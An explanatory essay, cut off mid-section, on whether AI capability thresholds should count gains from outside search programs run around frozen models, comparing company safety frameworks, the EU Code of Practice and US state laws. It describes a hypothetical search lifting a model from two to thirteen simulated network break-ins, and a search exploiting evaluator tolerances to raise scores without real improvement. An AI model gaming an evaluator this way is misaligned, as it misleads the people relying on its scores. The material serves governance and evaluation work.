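# Should Capability Thresholds Count Gains from Cheap Outside Search Around a Frozen Model?

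## Frozen models, outside search and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's safety framework, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards. The ability might be helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Developers look for such abilities mostly by testing a model before they release it. But an unaltered model can give better results later, because other people can write a program around it that requests hundreds of attempts, scores each one and has the model improve on the best. Running such a program can cost about a dollar for some mathematical puzzles. Governance researchers and developers have not settled whether a threshold should count what these programs achieve.

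### What it means to leave a model unchanged

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data.

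After training, the weights are a file of numbers. Using the model, called inference, means giving it a prompt and having a computer do arithmetic with those numbers to produce text. This does not change the file. Inference compute is the computing used to run a model in this way, as opposed to training it.

A frozen model is a trained model whose weights the user does not change. Most people who use AI through a website or a paid programming interface use a frozen model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot recall them. An open-weight model is also frozen when people run it without changing its weights.

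A model with frozen weights can still give different answers. The answer changes with the prompt, and it usually varies even when the prompt stays the same, because inference normally includes a random draw among likely next words. Some of the possible outputs are better than others, and a program can search for those.

### One search, step by step

Outside search is a program around a frozen model that asks for many candidate answers, scores them, keeps the best and asks for improvements. In evolutionary search, the best-known kind, the program keeps a population of candidates and has the model alter or combine the better ones. Researchers like to try these programs on a harmless puzzle: place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The circles may differ in size. If circle $i$ has radius $r_i$ and its centre is the point $c_i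 = (x_i, y_i)$, a legal arrangement satisfies

$$\min(x_i,\; 1-x_i,\; y_i,\; 1-y_i) \ge r_i, \qquad \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert \ge r_i + r_j$$

for every circle and every pair of circles, where $\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert$ is the distance between two centres. The score is $\sum_i r_i$. Finding a good arrangement is hard. Checking one is trivial: 26 circles against the walls, 325 pairs against each other, one sum.

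The search begins with a starting program that outputs a legal arrangement, however poor. *FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used one that gives a total of about 0.96.

Next, the search program sends the model a request for a change. The request contains the current code, its score, often some earlier attempts, and any advice a person has written. The circle-packing prompt in *SeaEvo* (2026) describes the model as an expert mathematician, gives the total that an earlier system reached, and adds hints that dense regions tend towards hexagonal patterns and that perfect symmetry may not be best near the edges. A similar prompt in *Helix* (2026) also requires the reply to quote the lines of code to remove and give their replacements.

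The search program makes the edit, runs the new code and passes the arrangement to the evaluator. An evaluator is the test, simulator, checker or person that scores each candidate in a search; here it is a few lines of code that apply the inequalities above and add up the radii. If the candidate is better, the search program adds it to a database of good programs, where it may become the parent of the next attempt. It usually discards worse candidates, though many systems keep some unusual or mediocre ones so that the search does not get stuck on a single idea. The search program then writes a new request from the updated database and repeats the cycle until the budget is spent.

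Chen and colleagues' search reached a total of 2.636 with one pair of models, for $1.68 in model fees, and did practically as well with a cheaper pair for $0.55. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives 2.634 as the best known total before such systems were applied to the puzzle.

In symbols, adapted slightly from Chen and colleagues, let $D_t$ be the database after $t$ rounds, $C$ the rule that turns it into a prompt, $G$ the model and $E$ the evaluator. Each round draws a new candidate and files it with its score:

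$$x_{t+1} \sim G\big(\cdot \mid C(D_t)\big), \qquad D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \{(x_{t+1}, E(x_{t+1}))\}$$

$G$ has no subscript $t$ because the model is the same in round 1,000 as in round 1. Everything accumulated between those rounds is stored in $D$, outside the weights.

The loop raises the evaluator's score, which may differ slightly from what the evaluator's author meant to measure. *ThetaEvolve* notes that one popular evaluator for this puzzle allows overlaps of up to a millionth, another allows a ten-millionth, and a third allows none. Chen and colleagues report that their best packing includes small increases in radius that fit within the tolerance. This is harmless for circles, and shrinking the radii slightly fixes it. With a less accurate evaluator, the search could raise the score a lot without getting any better at the real task.

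### Who brings what

Most later systems copy Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve or are compared with it. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person defines what counts as a solution and the system works out how to reach one. The person supplies the evaluator, a starting program and, optionally, background such as equations or relevant papers. The commercial version divides the work in the same way. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the models, the database and the component that writes prompts as Google's part, and leaves the evaluator to the customer. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, likewise takes two files from its user, a starting solution and a scoring script.

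The evaluator often takes the most work. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope, because the loop needs a machine-readable score for every candidate. Even in mathematics, where candidates are easy to score, choosing the right score can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. A figure like $1.68 covers only model fees and leaves out that labour.

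Almost anyone, however, can afford to run the loop. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, ran a bare version overnight on a home PC, using about 400 lines of Python and $27.72 in fees, on a dozen sizes of the circle puzzle. Eight of the fourteen requests to the model produced a new best program, five produced one that did not beat the incumbent, and one produced no usable code. The run beat ten published records, but the starting program had already beaten all ten, and the loop improved the total by about another one percent. A final score is not enough to determine how much of the result came from the model, the loop, the starting point or the person who set things up.

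The search budget is the money, tokens, time and skill an actor can spend on outside search for one goal. Tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill a model's input and output. The definition includes skill because the search needs an evaluator to judge candidates. Someone with $10,000 who can't tell a good candidate from a bad one effectively has a smaller search budget than someone with the same money who can.

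### Neighbouring techniques, and where the borders blur

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while outside search improves the answer without changing them. *ThetaEvolve* and *Helix* combine an evolutionary loop with further training, so the model changes as the search runs. They share most of their machinery with frozen-model systems but fall outside the definition.

Longer reasoning by the model itself also leaves its weights unchanged. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and more steps often improve answers to hard problems. The model drafts and discards these ideas within one reply, with no outside score to correct it, whereas in outside search a separate program discards candidates based on a test that, if well designed, a merely persuasive answer can't pass. Both methods use inference compute, and people combine them freely,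 so total compute use doesn't distinguish them.

Of these distinctions, the one between outside search and ordinary tool use is the least clear. A scaffold is any software around a model that gives it tools, memory, prompts or a working procedure, and outside search is one kind. A chatbot with a calculator has a scaffold but does not search, because nothing generates rival answers and picks among them. CoCoEvolve, built at the data company Snowflake by Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (*Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, 2026), combines search with tool use. It runs an outer search loop, but the changes in each round are proposed by a coding agent, a model with tools that can look up past attempts, run small experiments and test its own draft before submitting it. The thing being improved can itself be a scaffold, such as another agent's instructions and tool descriptions.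 The search then produces a better way of using a model, which someone else can copy without repeating the search. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaEvolve among AI agents, alongside coding assistants.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a wider category called non-model gains, which are improvements that do not come from a better base model. It divides them into inference gain (more computing at the time of use), systems gain (better scaffolds and similar additions) and asset gain (access to something restricted, such as classified data). Outside search combines inference and systems gain. It can also involve asset gain when the evaluator is restricted, such as a government's private range for practising cyberattacks. Non-model gains also include fine-tuning for a narrow use, so not all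 of them leave the model frozen.

### What a threshold does

If a model reaches a capability threshold, specified safeguards must be in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published frameworks of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine. The companies derive these thresholds from threat models, which are plausible stories of how an AI system could lead to catastrophe. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common subjects.

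Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. In some, the model answers questions that biologists wrote for the evaluation or tries to break into simulated networks. Others measure how well novices perform a task with and without the model. Developers then compare the results with the threshold, which often takes considerable judgment because few thresholds reduce to a single score.

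If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer may have to guard the weights against more capable thieves. It may also have to restrict what users can get from the model, for example by blocking or monitoring certain requests. If it cannot put adequate protections in place, it may have to hold back the release or stop training.

All this depends on elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance. They may train away its refusals, write expert prompts, give it tools or let it run for longer. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that these testers, with this much effort, did not bring it out. METR warns that tests without dedicated elicitation can seriously underestimate what a model can do.

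### Monday and Friday

Suppose a developer tests a model on twenty break-ins in a simulated computer network, and its framework requires stronger safeguards if the model succeeds at ten or more. The testers give the model standard tools and a few tries at each break-in. It succeeds at two, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards.

On Friday, a stranger with a paid account and a public copy of the simulated network finishes a search program. It requests 300 attempts at each task, runs every attempt against the copy, and sends the most promising ones back to the model with their error messages. At ten cents an attempt, this costs $600. The program completes thirteen of the twenty tasks using the same model weights as on Monday.

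The rise from two to thirteen is a post-release gain, meaning that people can do more with an unchanged model after it is released. Whether the threshold has been crossed depends on which of three possible things it applies to.

The threshold could apply to the model itself. The model did not change during the week, so it cannot have crossed the threshold between Monday and Friday. Either it was already over the threshold on Monday and the test missed this, or it is still under and the extra eleven break-ins are due to the stranger's program. A developer who takes this view has to decide how much outside help the model can get in a test that still shows what the model can do.

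A second possibility is that the threshold applies to the model together with its scaffold. Monday's result was then correct for the combination the testers ran, and the new combination that appeared on Friday exceeds the threshold. The developer did not build that combination and may not know it exists. If the developer hosts the model, it can still watch for such use and cut it off, but it can do neither if the model is open-weight.

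The threshold could instead be defined for an actor with a given budget. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly frame their tests this way, asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. The result then depends on which actor the framework specifies. A person with $50 and an afternoon might have completed four of the twenty break-ins, and a team of security engineers with $50,000 perhaps all of them.

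## What company frameworks and laws count today

Whether an outsider's search program pushes a model over a threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the European Union and several American states have written rules that bear on this. The rules differ on what to judge (the bare model or a system built from it), how hard the tester must try, whose resources the tester should assume, and when the developer must test again after release. Most expect testers to use scaffolds before release, but hardly any clearly require new tests when an outsider builds a better scaffold around an unchanged model. None specifies how many attempts or how much inference compute a tester should use.

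A little notation makes the wordings easier to compare. Let $P(m, s, b)$ be the best result that a frozen model $m$ gives inside scaffold $s$ on search budget $b$. On the day of the test, people know a set of scaffolds $S_0$, and the tester can spend $b_0$. By a later day $t$ people know a larger set $S_t$, because published scaffolds rarely disappear. If an outsider can spend at least as much as the tester did, and extra budget never makes the best result worse, then

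$$\max_{s \in S_0} P(m, s, b_0) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S_t} P(m, s, b_t)$$

although $m$ is the same on both sides. Developers differ mainly over which set of scaffolds a tester should have in mind. They write much less about $b$.

### OpenAI: the best scaffolds of the day

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars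 in damage.

OpenAI is not consistent about what has to reach the threshold. For High in biology, it asks what the model can do for a novice with basic technical training. For Critical in cybersecurity, it describes a "tool-augmented model" that finds unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writes working exploits for them without human help. A model can reach Critical in biology if someone can connect it to laboratory equipment to make a dangerous agent from start to finish. At the Critical level, OpenAI therefore judges a model together with its tools, but it doesn't specify how elaborate the tools may be.

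The instructions to testers are firmer. Testers should approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could extract from the model, using the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could. Public search programs such as ShinkaEvolve are available scaffolds, so a tester who took the instructions literally would run one wherever the task has a usable evaluator.

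In the notation above, OpenAI tests against $S_0$. It also accepts the inequality, since it treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get out of the model. OpenAI promises to take this uncertainty into account, watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed, but it sets no numerical margin. Its automated tests have preset scores that indicate a possible crossing. An internal Safety Advisory Group can then ask for deeper work, such as attempts by human experts, before weighing all the evidence. If the limit were ten break-ins and a model completed nine, the group might or might not count that as a crossing.

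OpenAI's framework also does not specify the adversary's budget. Cost matters earlier, when OpenAI decides which dangers to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not have been caused with 2021 tools at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost. A cheap search that let more people afford an expensive attack would fit this criterion, but the framework does not use the criterion to set a spending limit for tests.

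After release, the framework applies to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a threshold. OpenAI's examples are:

- a frontier model that it plans to release;
- an agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees use it;
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights;
- an update or smaller copy that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

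These are all things OpenAI itself does. A powerful search agent built around an old model could need its own assessment if OpenAI built it, but if someone else did, only OpenAI's general promise to watch for new techniques would apply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, keeps the lower-bound principle and adds safety margins. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence. The company commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and it could list a much better public search program among them. The middle tier for cyberattacks refers to a small organisation gaining substantial capability. OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practice, so the older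 framework's instruction to use the best scaffolds still applies.

The older framework may not last long. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because a forthcoming model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same day, cites preliminary evidence that Astra might meet that threshold. Two weeks later the company decided that it did, the first time it had rated a model Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases the decision on the model's ability, "with the right tools and access", to find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

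OpenAI then published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. It sorts safeguards into three stages (research, internal use and outside release), according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For example, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These measures govern how OpenAI contains a model, not how hard it tests one.

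### Google: the systems people will probably build

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, directs testers to look further ahead, to "systems that will likely be produced with the model". It uses Critical Capability Levels, each of which is the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. Although these levels are defined in terms of a model, Google's testers also try to apply suitable scaffolding, inference compute and other additions.

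Google's target therefore lies somewhere between $S_0$ and $S_t$, because the tester should include scaffolds that do not exist yet if someone will probably build them. Google also explicitly mentions inference compute, which matters because a search program can get most of its advantage from running a standard scaffold hundreds of times. However, the commitment is softer than OpenAI's. Google says that its testers "seek to" do this, with "appropriate" additions, so a tester who made ten attempts per task could claim compliance as easily as one who made a thousand.

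The attacker resources a tester should assume depend on the type of danger. Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to actors with low to medium resources. Its cyber threshold refers only to sufficient help with high-impact attacks, without specifying an attacker. For the simulated break-ins, a tester would therefore have to take the attacker and their budget from Google's more detailed risk scenarios.

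Google also sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels, to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This gap is a buffer against progress between tests, including progress in scaffolding. If the buffer starts to look too small, Google can test more often or move the alert thresholds. Google does not say how large the buffer is.

Google formally reassesses a released model when there is a new version. At the end of a post-training run, it first checks whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and then whether the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. An outside search program involves no post-training run and no new version, so it would not trigger these checks. Less formally, Google monitors its models after release and may consider "capability improvements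 after the risk assessment" when it judges its safeguards. It may also revise a model's safety case, the structured argument that a risk is acceptable, based on what it learns from this monitoring. These provisions allow Google to respond to an outside search program, but they do not set a date or a level of gain at which it must.

Google says in a note on machine-learning research that its tests need to be conservative because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect any outside group to work much harder at that than Google does. It may therefore use its own progress as evidence alongside formal tests.

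A model reaches Google's lower threshold for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google can observe this in its own work, so if a system like AlphaEvolve speeds up its research, the gain counts automatically, whatever mixture of model, scaffold and search produced it. The higher threshold is full automation of any Google team working on AI capabilities, at a total cost roughly comparable to the team's, so a search that did the same work at fifty times the cost would not qualify.

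Google also expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It counts the system's gains when it decides whether a model has crossed this threshold, but it also treats the dependence on the system as a reason for lighter protection of the weights. Its reasoning is that if much of the power lies in the surrounding system, a thief who steals only the weights gets less, so the most expensive protection for them is harder to justify.

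### Anthropic: from a six-month clock to regular reports

Anthropic used to have the most explicit rules on later scaffolding but has since removed them. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months and included figures such as 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figures with a general duty to match the effort potential attackers would make, and lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

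Part of the reason was that short deadlines had led to hurried tests. Anthropic had a written duty to elicit its models' capabilities, but in a review of that first year on its policy page, the company acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (Anthropic, 2026). In best-of-N, a tester draws $N$ answers from the model and keeps the best one, which is about the simplest form of outside search. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

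Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, takes the stricter approach. For a model that needed full testing, Anthropic had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A footnote defined "widely accessible" as available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A public search program that runs on a home computer fits this definition. In the notation above, the tester had to consider $S_t$, excluding surprising advances and scaffolds that only a rich or well-connected group could use.

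The policy required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to draw conclusions about realistic attackers. They had to test versions without safety training and consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to forecast informally how far improvements in elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

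A new round of full testing could be required after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms, or after six months, during which fine-tuning and other elicitation methods would have accumulated. Anthropic explicitly counted better prompting and agent scaffolding among those methods, and it used a fixed period because it had no good way to measure their combined effect. The rule covered existing models as well as new ones, so a released model could need a complete retest because other people had had six months to build things around it. No other company framework discussed here has addressed post-release gains as directly.

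Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It no longer contains the elicitation clause, the forecasts, the test for surprising advances or the six-month retest. Anthropic instead promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that a model is dangerous, for example by testing its capabilities. METR's 2025 comparison of company policies found provisions on elicitation in seven of them, including Anthropic's, but version 3.4 would be hard to include in that count.

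The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

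The new policy is more precise than the old one about the resources to assume an actor has. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons describes a well-resourced team that could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of roughly a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote specifies that the team has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes. At ten cents an attempt, one million dollars would buy ten million attempts, so a tester assessing this team would have to consider very large searches. For known weapons, the actor is still an individual or group with a basic technical education. One way to reach the threshold for automated AI research is for the models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Neither version has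 a threshold for cyberattacks, so the simulated break-ins would not trigger anything under this policy.

Regular reports have replaced the timed retest. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, with evidence about what each can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Released models are therefore reviewed at least as often as before, but Anthropic can use existing test results because the policy does not require new tests for each report. Anthropic must also publish additional analyses between reports, but only for more capable or riskier models, not for a new scaffold around an old one. It would probably not assess the stranger's program until the next scheduled report, and then only if its staff decided that the program mattered.

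Scrutiny has now partly replaced rules. At least 200 employees see the full report, and an outside reviewer must examine it if it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A good reviewer could ask whether Anthropic had tried a search, whereas Version 2.1 required a comparable effort without anyone having to ask.

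### The European Union: a duty for the model's whole life

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. A model becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The Act places its strictest duties for models on companies that provide models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under these definitions, a frozen model inside a search program seems to be a system, but the model's provider has the duty to assess systemic risk.

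The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, connects the two. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed it. The Code treats elicitation as technical work that enhances a model during an evaluation, so that the test covers what people can probably get out of it. Appendix 3 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, for example through more computing at the time of use, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. Signatories must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario. They must also match the setting in which they expect people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools.

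Under the appendix, evaluation teams also need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Outside search uses compute in much the same ways. The Code doesn't specify how much compute is enough, and the "state of the art" changes as researchers publish better methods. A signatory that tested a model in 2025 without evolutionary search might have complied then, but might not comply if it ran the same test on the same model today.

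METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a sample company policy, with some wording of METR's own. It says a developer should consider a model's "affordances", the opportunities that its surroundings give it, such as tool use and parallel computing (running many copies at once). The imaginary company in the draft repeats its full assessment whenever the model's capabilities, configurations or affordances change materially, or when there is a material change in the assumptions behind the company's acceptance of the risk. It also reassesses its most capable released models at least every six months.

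Under one exception to the six-month rule, a company may skip the reassessment if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since its last report to the EU's AI Office. If an outsider builds a search program around the frozen model, a lawyer who treats capabilities as a property of the weights could argue that nothing has changed, while another could argue that the program gave the model a new affordance. The Code's examples of reasons to update a model report support the second reading, since they include additional tools, more inference compute, and material changes in how people use the model or build it into AI systems. An outsider can bring about all of these without the provider's help. Of the current texts, the Code comes closest to an explicit trigger for post-release gains, although someone still has to notice the change and judge it material.

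METR quotes guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, under which the provider must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's "entire lifecycle". This lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes any later development by the provider or on its behalf.

The guidelines also deal with outsiders who modify a model. As a rough rule, someone downstream becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute:

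$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original training}}$$

Outside search involves no training, so the left-hand side is zero however much inference the searcher runs. The searcher therefore doesn't become the model's provider, and the duty to assess the model stays with the original developer.

### American states: the company's own text becomes binding

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The total includes computing for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications by the developer. Computing that customers use to run the model does not count, so a model below the threshold stays below it however well it performs inside a search.

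The law defines catastrophic risk by the harm that could result. OpenAI summarizes this as the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The statute counts serious injuries along with deaths. It excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, so harm from a combination can count when the model's contribution was material. The legislators did not attach a percentage to "materially". In the simulated break-ins, the model writes every attempt, so its contribution is hard to dismiss. Whether the contribution was material would be less clear for a run like Sander's circle packing, where the starting program had already beaten the records.

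The central requirement of California's law, as Anthropic describes it, is that developers publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. For large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the framework must cover the thresholds they use and how they assess whether a model has reached them, but the law does not specify how to elicit the model's capabilities. They must review the framework at least once a year and can be fined for breaking their own published commitments. A company that promises to test with the best available scaffolds therefore gives the state something definite to enforce, while a vaguer commitment is easier to keep.

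A company's legally binding framework may differ from its best-known one. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and calls the *Responsible Scaling Policy* its voluntary safety policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, which the voluntary policy's thresholds leave out. Removing the elicitation clause from the voluntary policy therefore did not by itself change Anthropic's obligations in California. As a signatory to the European Code, Anthropic must also still elicit model capabilities at a state-of-the-art level in Europe.

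SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The developer explains in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. A customer's search program is neither a new model nor a modified version, so it does not by itself require a report, although a developer could promise in its framework to respond to such programs.

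New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and likewise rely on frameworks that large developers publish. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). An auditor could compare the scaffolds a developer promised to use with the ones its testers ran.

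### The answers side by side

| Text | What it judges | How hard the tester must try | Whose resources | What prompts a new test after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Models, some agentic systems; a model with tools for Critical in cybersecurity | Best scaffolds available at the time, top settings, almost no refusals | The adversary in the threat model; no budget given | OpenAI's own new or changed deployments; new elicitation techniques "as needed" |
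| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Models, by tiers of capability | State-of-the-art evaluations; result is a lower bound; safety margins | Novices or small organisations in some tiers | Monitoring and incidents; OpenAI also records when its reasons for accepting the risk would fail |
| Google, version 3.1 | Models, tested through the systems people will probably build; actual acceleration for AI research | "Appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute | Low to medium for weapons; none named for cyber | A materially more capable new version; monitoring may prompt more |
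| Anthropic, version 2.1 (replaced) | The model, with allowance for widely accessible enhancements | Enough to match realistic attackers, plus forecasts of better elicitation | A moderately resourced group | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated enhancements |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | AI systems, through thresholds and an overall view of risk | "Significant effort" | From people with basic training to a team with millions of dollars | No fixed retest; a Risk Report every three to six months |
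| EU Code of Practice | The model, including its tools, scaffolds and uses | State-of-the-art elicitation with adequate compute | Relevant misuse actors and expected users | Material changes, including in tools, inference compute or integrations; six-monthly updates for top models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | The model, and its material contribution when combined with other software | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Left to the framework | A new or substantially modified model means a new report; retesting depends on the framework |

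## When search can add to what a model does

None of these rules specifies how many attempts testers should make. The number hardly matters for some tasks, but for others, extra attempts costing a few dollars turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. Elementary probability is enough to tell these tasks apart.

### Trying again

The simplest search gives the model the same prompt over and over and stops at the first answer that works. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability $p$, that the tries are independent, and that the searcher can recognise a success. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

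$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, a searcher who continues until something works needs $1/p$ tries on average. If each try costs $c$, the expected cost is $c/p$. Some searchers will need more tries than average, and a 95% chance of success takes about $3/p$ tries.

The stranger in the simulated break-ins made 300 attempts at each task, for $30 a task. If those attempts were independent, a task that the model completes once in 100 tries on average would have a 95% chance of being completed at least once. The chance is 26% for a task it completes once in 1,000 tries, and 3% for one it completes once in 10,000. A tester who tried each of these three tasks five times would most likely see no successes on any of them.

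### Why the average success rate misleads

The formula holds for one task, but it overestimates the success rate on a whole test when $p$ is the average across problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, has an average success rate of 27% on a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. With that average as $p$, the formula predicts that ten tries would solve 96% of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the success rate on each problem instead and got 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

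The gap can be much larger. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2B, a small Google model, 10,000 tries at each of a set of competitive programming problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose more than 300-fold, from 0.02% on a single try to 7.1%, but if every problem had had the same 0.02% chance on each try, 10,000 tries would have solved 86% of them. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula with an average $p$ gives an upper bound on the share solved, and that the actual share falls further below it as the tasks become more unequal in difficulty.

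Brown and colleagues found that the average often follows what they call an inference scaling law. In the form that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use, it is

$$-\log(\text{average success after } k \text{ tries}) \approx a k^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the tasks. This looks odd at first, because on any single problem the chance of failure shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the slow average comes from a few problems with a tiny $p$, which make up more and more of the remaining failures. In one common model of how difficulty varies, the share of unsolved problems is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, so halving it means multiplying the number of tries by $2^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, each halving takes about ten times as many tries. If $p$ is exactly zero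 for some problems, no number of tries will solve them.

*Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that the model writes longer answers where its success rate is low, so hard tasks also tend to cost more per try. If $c$ is the average price per try, $c/p$ therefore underestimates the cost of a hard task.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for fresh answers to the same prompt. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions in which a small model answered 500 mathematics problems, and found that its success rate on each problem barely changed between sessions. Independence is a worse assumption for outside search, where the prompt contains earlier attempts and a mistaken idea can persist through hundreds of them. Adding a second model may also help less than expected. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another small model, so the two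 mostly fail on the same problems.

All this makes it hard to predict the results of a large search from a small test. Suppose a model passes 10% of tasks with one try at each. If it has a 10% chance at every task, 300 tries would solve practically all of them, but it might instead always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case 300 tries would add nothing. Giving the model more tries narrows the possibilities, but *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that a test with $n$ tries per task cannot by itself determine the success rate beyond $n$ tries, even with an unlimited supply of tasks. A forecaster therefore has to assume something about how many very hard tasks there are. With a good assumption, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent $b$ on artificial data using 100 to 10,000 times less computing than they needed when extending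 the observed curve.

### Keeping partial progress

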